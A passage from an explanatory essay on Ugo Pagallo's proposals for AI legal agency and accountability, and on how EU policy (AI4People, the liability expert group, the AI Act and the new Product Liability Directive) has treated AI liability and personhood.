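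In *Vital, Sophia, and Co*, Pagallo concedes this danger but also points to the opposite one, that when many people and programs contribute to a harm, a court may be unable to determine who was responsible, and nobody pays. Some legal systems have already responded with new forms of corporate guilt, for example by adding together what different employees knew. Making AI systems accountable might close the gap in a similar way, and registers, insurance and funds could keep money available for victims. Pagallo also denies that personhood depends on accountability. Children and people with severe mental illness remain legal persons even when they cannot answer for their contracts, and New Zealand has made the Whanganui river a legal person. He also cites the Ganges and the Yamuna, though India's Supreme Court had suspended their status in 2017.

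These examples are mostly sound, but they don't answer the objection to giving robots legal status. The law protects a child for the child's own sake, and the Whanganui River partly for the sake of the Māori tribes who regard it as an ancestor. Two human guardians speak for the river. Bryson and her colleagues see nothing in a robot that needs this kind of protection. The main remaining reason to give it legal status is accountability, which they think the status would weaken.

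Distinguishing legal persons from legal agents does not help here, because a cap on liability shields the operator whichever term a statute uses for the robot. Compulsory insurance for the whole loss would remove the danger, but then the insurer pays the victim and the robot's status adds nothing. Pagallo compares a fund built into self-driving shared cars with the public funds that compensate victims of road accidents, such as the one under an Italian decree of 2005. But the public funds work without treating a car as an agent.

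Pagallo's best argument concerns untraceable harm, but strict liability for the operator could cover many of those losses too. Chesterman thinks people often overstate such gaps in liability, and that AI personality would more likely benefit the producers and users it shielded from claims. That shielding therefore remains a concern unless the human operator is still liable for whatever the fund and the insurer do not pay.

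### Solum's question and Sophia's passport

A machine might also deserve personhood for its own sake. Lawrence Solum, an American legal scholar, examined this possibility in a much-cited 1992 article. He considered the objections that AIs are not human, that they lack some essential quality, and that they ought to be property. He concluded that none of these objections could rule out AI personhood on purely conceptual grounds.

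Pagallo accepts this, and writes that machines were not self-conscious, had no human-like intentions and could not suffer. He was judging the AI systems of 2018, years before the public could hold long conversations with language models, and he offered no test for any of the three qualities. He also quotes Leibniz's remark that a mind's present horizon does not limit its future one, so by his own reasoning later systems need to be judged afresh. His case for accountable agency does not depend on whether machines have these qualities. Personhood would have much wider effects, and he repeats Solum's warning that it could separate the idea of a person from that of a human being. Nobody knows how that would affect constitutional rights or crimes that require intent.

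Some organisations and governments gave AI systems roles or status usually reserved for people before this question was settled. In May 2014 Deep Knowledge, a Hong Kong venture capital firm, announced that it had appointed to its board a program called Vital, which picked investments in therapies for age-related disease. In October 2016 the Finnish company Tieto put an expert system called Alicia T. on the leadership team of a new business unit and said it would be able to vote. A year later Saudi Arabia gave citizenship to Sophia, a talking humanoid robot from Hanson Robotics, and the United Nations Development Programme then named it an Innovation Champion.

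Pagallo thinks the roles of Vital and Alicia T. may make sense as forms of business agency, but he sees no good reason for Sophia's citizenship. He compares it to Caligula's plan to make his horse a senator, and suggests that courts may one day overturn such decisions because they have no rational basis. But Vital is weaker evidence for agency than he assumed. Chesterman reports that the firm never appointed it to any position under Hong Kong law, and that the managing partner later admitted the firm had merely treated it as a board member with observer status. Similarly, Albania's government presented an AI system called Diella as a minister in 2025, but according to Pizzetti, the prime minister kept full political and legal responsibility for it.

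### Testing the rules first

Pagallo calls agency an empirical question because nobody yet has the data on robots' errors that insurance premiums and funds depend on. He quotes a warning from a US Navy-sponsored study that we might have to "use the first deaths to determine the level of risk". He also criticises Italy's drone rules for the opposite mistake of regulating so tightly that no experience accumulates.

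Pagallo's solution relies on another of Hart's distinctions, between primary and secondary rules. Primary rules tell people what to do, such as to drive on the right or to pay for the damage they cause. Secondary rules are about the primary rules, and include rules of change, which govern how a legal system makes, amends and repeals them. Pagallo wants lawmakers to use rules of change to test different primary rules for robots on a small scale before adopting one for everybody.

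Pagallo's model is Japan, where the government has created special zones, called *Tokku*, in which developers can test robots among ordinary people. The zone in Fukuoka has dealt with road traffic law since 2003, and the one in Tsukuba, which opened in 2011, deals with safety governance and tax. He sees European counterparts in Sweden's trial of self-driving cars on public roads and in Audi's tests on the German A9 motorway.

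In the United States, competition between states can serve a similar purpose. Justice Louis Brandeis argued in 1932 that a single state could try out a new policy without risk to the rest of the country. Nevada authorised driverless cars in June 2011, and by February 2018 another 20 states and the District of Columbia had laws about them. Pagallo concedes that this method has limits. A manufacturer that sells everywhere may build to the strictest state's rules, which leaves little variety to learn from. Different rules can also fragment the market, and competition is provisional because its purpose is to discover which rule to adopt nationally. He pointed to a federal bill on self-driving cars that the House of Representatives passed in September 2017, but the Senate let it lapse.

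More fundamentally, a trial cannot settle questions of fairness. It can show how often purchasing programs run out of money, but not whether the importer or the grower ought to bear the shortfall. A trial is also likely to miss the abuse that Bryson and her colleagues fear, because companies that volunteer for a supervised zone have good reason to behave well while they are in it.

### Sandboxes under the AI Act

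The EU now has its own form of legal experimentation, the regulatory sandbox, in which a company develops and tests an AI system for a limited time under a plan agreed with the authorities. As adopted, the AI Act of 2024 required each member state to have at least one sandbox in operation, alone or jointly with other states, by 2 August 2026. Spain had already created one by decree in November 2023. Two years later the Commission proposed letting its AI Office run a sandbox at EU level.

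A *Tokku* is a place where the public encounters robots, while a sandbox is a supervised procedure that may include real-world trials. Companies in a sandbox that follow the plan and the authorities' guidance in good faith do not face administrative fines under the Act. Under strict conditions, they may also reuse personal data to develop certain systems in the public interest. But they remain liable under ordinary law for any harm to third parties.

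That protects bystanders, but it also means a sandbox alone cannot test what Pagallo most wants to test. If the coffee importer entered its purchasing program, the authorities could observe how often the program misread harvest reports, but the importer would still owe the grower the full €80,000. To try out a capped fund, a member state would have to change its contract law for the duration of the trial. The Japanese zones Pagallo describes dealt with traffic, safety and tax, and none gave a robot a legal status of its own.

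### Recent proposals

American states are free to experiment with the legal status of AI, and they have mostly used that freedom to rule out personhood. Idaho did so in 2022, in a law that also denies personhood to animals and the natural environment. Utah followed in 2024, the same year it set up a state programme to test rules on AI. A bill introduced in Ohio in September 2025 would go further by declaring AI systems non-sentient and barring them from owning property or serving as company directors.

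Pagallo's distinction has a practical use. The laws of Idaho and Utah forbid AI personhood, but a legislature could arguably still attach a fund to a program without contradicting them. Ohio's ban on AI systems owning property would rule out a fund that belonged to the program itself.

The European Parliament dropped its support for the idea in October 2020, when it declared that AI systems do not need legal personality. Pizzetti nevertheless proposes a new status of "legal agentivity" for the most advanced systems, between a thing and a person. They could have limited rights and responsibilities but never dignity. If robots had dignity, he argues, the law would have to balance it against that of human beings, and strict special rules for robots would become harder to defend. He distinguishes this status from Pagallo's peculium, which he sees as a way of limiting debts rather than a status.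 He presents his proposal as speculation and accepts that the law can go on treating robots as products. He also asks where a robot with legal personality would get the money to meet its obligations, but he does not answer this question for his own proposal.

Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind and his co-authors are more willing to use the word "person". In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), they describe personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can take apart. The society could give an AI agent just enough of the bundle to make contracts and be sanctioned for breaking them, without deciding whether the agent is conscious. This is very close to Pagallo's accountable agent, although he wanted to avoid calling it a person. It also has the same problem, because sanctioning an agent with nothing to lose does not compensate anyone.

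## What did Pagallo contribute to European AI policy, and what did the EU adopt?

Pagallo's advice reached European institutions mainly through three collective works. He co-wrote the ethical framework that the AI4People project published in 2018, was the first-listed author of its 2019 governance report, and belonged to an expert group that advised the European Commission on liability. None of these works identifies who wrote which passage, so the positions he signed may not match what he would have proposed alone. The EU has since adopted most of the expert group's advice on software updates. It has not adopted the group's most ambitious proposal, a general rule that operators of risky AI systems must pay for harm regardless of fault.

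### Principles and redress

AI4People is a forum for researchers, companies, civil society groups and European institutions that began work in February 2018. Luciano Floridi, whose method of levels of abstraction Pagallo uses, chaired its scientific committee of twelve experts, and Pagallo was a member. Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018), in *AI4People—An Ethical Framework for a Good AI Society*, compared six earlier statements on AI ethics, which contained 47 principles between them. They condensed these into four principles from medical ethics and a fifth of their own:

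- Beneficence: AI should promote human well-being and dignity and help sustain the planet.
- Non-maleficence: developers and users should prevent harm, whether accidental or deliberate, including invasions of privacy.
- Autonomy: people should choose which decisions to hand over to machines, and be able to take them back.
- Justice: AI should spread its benefits widely and not create or worsen discrimination.
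- Explicability: people should be able to find out how a system works and who is responsible for it.

The fifth principle matters most for liability. If a bank's software refuses someone a loan, she needs to know the reason before she can tell whether the refusal was unfair, and who is responsible for the software before she can do anything about it.

The committee also made twenty recommendations, several of them to help people AI had already harmed. It wanted governments to assess whether ordinary civil courts could handle such cases, and to give courts better procedures and equipment for examining an algorithm's decisions. It proposed an "AI ombudsperson" to investigate allegedly unfair uses of AI, and mandatory liability insurance for some classes of AI product. The committee expected premiums to reflect each product's reliability, which would make unreliable robots more expensive. It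 also recommended audits for unfair bias, a new EU agency like the European Medicines Agency to evaluate AI products scientifically, and a system to monitor those products after release.

Two of the committee's recommendations relate to Pagallo's ideas. One is to create deregulated zones for testing AI, with a mention of the Japanese *Tokku*, his usual example. The other is that any system of redress must allocate accountability to "humans and/or organisations", which does not obviously allow for a program whose debts are paid from its own fund. Such a fund would be compatible with the recommendation if a human or a company remained liable for whatever it could not cover, but the committee did not discuss such funds.

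### Between legislation and self-regulation

AI4People's *On Good AI Governance* (2019) turned from principles to institutions. Pagallo and his nine co-authors argued that legislation alone adapts too slowly and that self-regulation lacks accountability. For example, the EU adopted a directive on electronic money in 2000, but new services such as PayPal soon forced it to intervene again, with a new directive in 2009. Self-regulation can work, as the age ratings on European video games show, but they thought it less resilient when society disagrees about what the problem is.

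They call their alternative "middle-out", and their main example is the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR. It sets out six principles, and each organisation that controls personal data decides how to meet them but must be able to prove that it has. They doubted that this model would suit AI as a whole. Nobody had agreed on a list of principles to enforce across every use of AI, and the law already had separate rules for cars, drones and medical software.

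Their own model is "S.M.A.R.T.", which stands for scalable, modular, adaptable, reflexive and technologically savvy. Under this model, regulators should be able to take on more work by adding resources, use different components for different fields, and adjust the rules as they learn more. They should also keep re-examining the risks and understand the technology they supervise.

The list of fourteen priority actions is shorter than it looks, because three items appear twice in slightly different words: public participation, debate across disciplines and a European observatory for AI. Others are general, such as support for research and education. The most concrete are these:

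- an observatory that would monitor AI in use and consider when new evidence calls for action
- special zones where researchers and the public could test AI systems together
- a benchmarking system that would let users compare how trustworthy AI products are
- a European fund to ease the transition to new kinds of jobs, similar to an existing fund for workers affected by globalisation

The "regulatory toolbox" contains eleven instruments. Regulatory sandboxes, digital innovation hubs and "innovation deals" help regulators learn before they set a rule. Compliance by design, computing architectures and "regulatory ontologies" build legal requirements into technology. An ontology here is a shared vocabulary that lets different computer systems treat a legal term the same way. The remaining tools are general principles and legal schemes, online dispute resolution, monitoring, standards with impact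 assessments, and an oversight agency. The agency would be a "meta-regulator" that helps specialised bodies, such as data protection authorities, deal with AI.

For a hospital robot that carries medicines, a regulator might start with a trial on one ward, use the results to write a safety standard for crowded corridors, and send small disputes to an online service. The toolbox gives little guidance on who should decide when to move to the next step. That decision is likely to be contentious, because a company that benefits from the trial rules has a reason to prolong the trial.

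### Did AI4People shape the AI Act?

AI4People was separate from the Commission's own High-Level Expert Group on AI, which had 52 members and wrote ethics guidelines. Pagallo was not on its member list, but four of his co-authors on the 2018 framework were: Luciano Floridi, Virginia Dignum, Raja Chatila and Francesca Rossi. Exeter College's *Professor Luciano Floridi appointed to the EU Commission High-Level Expert Group* (2018) announced Floridi's appointment, and TU Delft's *Virginia Dignum and Aimee van Wynsberghe appointed in new High-Level Expert Group* (2018) announced Dignum's.

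The AI4People Institute says that the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence "fully adopted" its framework, and that its work is "at the origin of the regulatory process that led to the AI Act". The first claim is true of the principles in the group's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), which lists all five and credits AI4People with proposing and justifying them. The final guidelines of April 2019 kept only four of them, namely respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, which AI4People had added. Beneficence no longer had its own heading.

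AI4People supplied some of the vocabulary of European AI policy, but there is little sign that it determined the structure of the AI Act. The European Parliament had already asked for legislation on robots in February 2017. The European Commission (2018) invited applications to the High-Level Expert Group on 9 March 2018, a few weeks after AI4People's launch but eight months before its framework appeared. The Act's preamble cites the group's 2019 guidelines but describes their principles as non-binding. The binding articles sort AI systems by risk and take many of their mechanisms, including conformity assessments and CE marks, from European product safety law.

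### The expert group on liability

Pagallo had a more direct role in another Commission group, which dealt with liability. One branch covered the existing Product Liability Directive, and the other, where Pagallo was one of sixteen members, covered new technologies. The new technologies branch met ten times between June 2018 and May 2019 and published its report on 21 November 2019, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. Its mandate covered only liability outside contract, which excluded the trading programs for which Pagallo had made his most original proposal.

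*Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), by the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, found that national laws gave victims at least basic protection, but that a justified claim could be too hard or expensive to prove when a system was complex and changed after sale. For technology that moves in public spaces and may cause significant harm, the group recommended strict liability for the operator, meaning whoever benefits from the operation and controls its risk. If a heavy factory robot leaves its path and hits someone on the street, the factory should pay even if nobody was careless.

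A driverless car may have two operators. The owner, or "frontend operator", chooses when and where to go, while a company, the "backend operator", supplies the maps and updates the software. The group would hold liable whichever operator has more control over the risk, and preferred that legislators specify in advance which one that is. It would normally exclude household appliances and stationary surgical robots from this rule.

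The group also proposed treating some machines like human helpers. If a hospital is liable for a surgeon's mistake, it should not escape liability by using a robot instead. Many national laws make an employer liable only if the employee did something wrong, so courts would need a standard for a machine's mistakes. The members reached no final conclusion, but they leaned towards judging machines by the human standard until they do better than people, and then by the performance of comparable machines. A robot clearly fails if its cut is twice as long as a human surgeon's. If the cut is shorter than a surgeon's but longer than the best robot's, the question is whether the hospital should have bought a better robot. Pagallo had compared robots with employees in 2013, and the group added a usable test to that comparison.

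Victims would generally still have to prove what caused their harm, but the group wanted to make this easier. It proposed that producers equip machines to record their operation where the records would help explain an accident and the cost is proportionate. If the records were missing, or the victim could not get reasonable access to them, the court would presume whatever the records would have been used to prove, unless the defendant showed otherwise. This would have helped a patient like Roland Mracek, who sued over a surgical robot that shut down during his operation but could not show that the malfunction had injured him.

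The group favoured compulsory insurance where harm is likely to be frequent or severe and operators may be unable to pay. But it warned that insurers may refuse to cover a risk they cannot calculate, in which case a duty to insure could keep a useful machine off the market. Where insurance is compulsory, the group said, a compensation fund should pay the victims of uninsured or unidentified machines.

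### The rejection of legal personality

The group concluded that autonomous systems do not need legal personality for liability purposes. A legal person needs assets to pay damages, so somebody would have to give the machine money, and that sum would cap what victims could recover. If a driverless car had too little, its victims would try to sue whoever benefits from it. If it had enough to pay everyone in full, making it a legal person would be a formality.

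This agrees with Pagallo's 2018 view that lawmakers should set aside full legal personhood for AI. The group cites his *Apples, oranges, robots* for the point that personality makes sense only if it helps the law cope with the new technology. Its conclusion does not rule out his proposal for accountable agents in contract law, since contract law was outside its mandate. But in tort, the group's argument about assets also counts against the digital peculium, which is a capped fund too. Pagallo had already accepted that the peculium would not cover most harm to strangers, so he could sign the report without contradicting himself.

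Critics thought the group had rejected legal personality too quickly. A registered machine with minimum capital and insurance could give victims a single defendant, much as a company does, and the businesses behind it could hold shares and split the losses. This is close to Pagallo's combination of funds, insurance and registers. But a law could also give victims a single defendant by naming one operator, without creating a new entity.

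The critics' other objections are more damaging. They doubted that one set of rules could suit everything from drones to diagnostic software, and found the line between high and low risk too vague. A smart appliance can start a house fire that kills guests, and trading software can do great damage without any physical movement. A doctor using diagnostic software might learn which liability rule applied only after a patient had sued. The proposals could also leave a victim facing an owner, a backend operator and a manufacturer, each blaming the others. A manufacturer could avoid the presumption by handing over records containing thousands of lines of data that the victim would have to pay an engineer to interpret, which for a small claim might cost more than the damages.

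### The AI Act

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Its bans, for example on certain kinds of social scoring, have applied since February 2025. Duties for developers of general-purpose models followed in August 2025, and the Commission gained powers to enforce them a year later. Most duties on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were originally due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, mainly because the supporting technical standards were not ready. In 2026 Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, backed new start dates of December 2027 for most high-risk systems and August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

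The delay shows a drawback of the middle-out approach. The Act states general requirements and leaves much of the technical detail to standards bodies in which industry takes part. This lets the rules keep up with technology, but companies had little practical guidance until those bodies finished their work.

Some of AI4People's 2018 recommendations have counterparts in the Act. People can ask for an explanation of certain decisions that rely on high-risk systems, and can complain to a national authority. Providers of high-risk systems must monitor them after sale and report serious incidents. But no EU agency evaluates AI products before release the way the European Medicines Agency evaluates drugs. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, national authorities supervise most other systems, and most providers of high-risk systems assess their own compliance. The Act does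 not give injured people a right to compensation.

In *The environmental challenges of AI in EU law* (2022), Pagallo, Jacopo Ciani Sciolla and Massimo Durante criticised the Commission's draft AI Act for concentrating on human beings and neglecting the environment. The final text addressed this objection only slightly, by requiring most developers of general-purpose models to document energy consumption and encouraging voluntary codes on sustainability.

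### Two directives on liability

The Act does not cover compensation, which was left to separate laws. In October 2020 Parliament called for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI, with compulsory insurance and a cap of €2 million for death or injury. It used the expert group's distinction between frontend and backend operators. In September 2022 the Commission took a milder approach, proposing two directives, one on AI liability and one on defective products.

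The AI Liability Directive would have left fault-based liability in place but made fault easier to prove. A visitor injured by a hospital's high-risk robot could have asked a court to order disclosure of evidence about the robot. If she proved that the hospital had breached a relevant duty of care, the court could in some circumstances have presumed that the breach caused the robot's behaviour. The Commission planned to reconsider strict liability after five years. But in February 2025 it announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

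The EU did adopt a new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853). Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. The German government approved its bill in December 2025. If a state misses the deadline, victims there cannot enforce the directive directly against a private manufacturer. AI4People had expected that changes like those proposed by the liability group would take three or four years, but this one will have taken seven.

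| The expert group's advice | EU law in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Operators of risky technology pay regardless of fault | No general EU rule; national law decides |
| Machines count like human helpers | No EU rule; national law decides |
| Makers answer for defects that arise from later updates | The new directive says so, if the maker controls the updates |
| Makers cannot plead that a defect was undiscoverable | The defence remains, but states may restrict it |
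| Machines record their operation | The AI Act requires this of high-risk systems, once those duties apply |
| Courts presume what missing records would have proved | Courts presume a defect if the maker fails to disclose evidence as ordered |
| Compulsory insurance for serious risks | No general duty for AI |
| No legal personality for machines | EU law gives them none |

The directive largely answers Pagallo's 2018 question of whether learning or updates can make a product defective. The old directive did not make clear whether it covered software. It also let a manufacturer escape liability by showing that the defect had probably not existed when the product went into circulation. The new directive expressly covers software, including AI systems, and removes that defence for defects caused by updates within the manufacturer's control, or by the lack of an update needed for safety. If a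 manufacturer's update makes the hospital's robot take corners too fast and it knocks down a visitor, the manufacturer can no longer escape liability by showing that the robot was safe when it was sold.

The rules are slightly less clear for a product that can keep learning after sale. Courts must take the effect of that ability into account, and the preamble says that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. But a change in behaviour is not automatically a defect. The visitor still has to show that the robot was less safe than people have a right to expect, and the manufacturer may argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific knowledge. If the hospital substantially modifies the robot outside the manufacturer's control, it can be liable as a manufacturer.

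The directive also makes some cases easier to prove. Courts must presume a defect if an obvious malfunction during ordinary use caused the damage. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant may only need to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. Mracek would have had a better chance under these rules, but he would still have needed some evidence that the shutdown probably injured him.

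Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, damage to property, or the loss or corruption of data. It excludes property used exclusively for work and any data used for work. A grower who loses €80,000 because a customer's purchasing program ordered too many coffee beans must still rely on national contract law, the field where Pagallo had most wanted a new legal status for machines.
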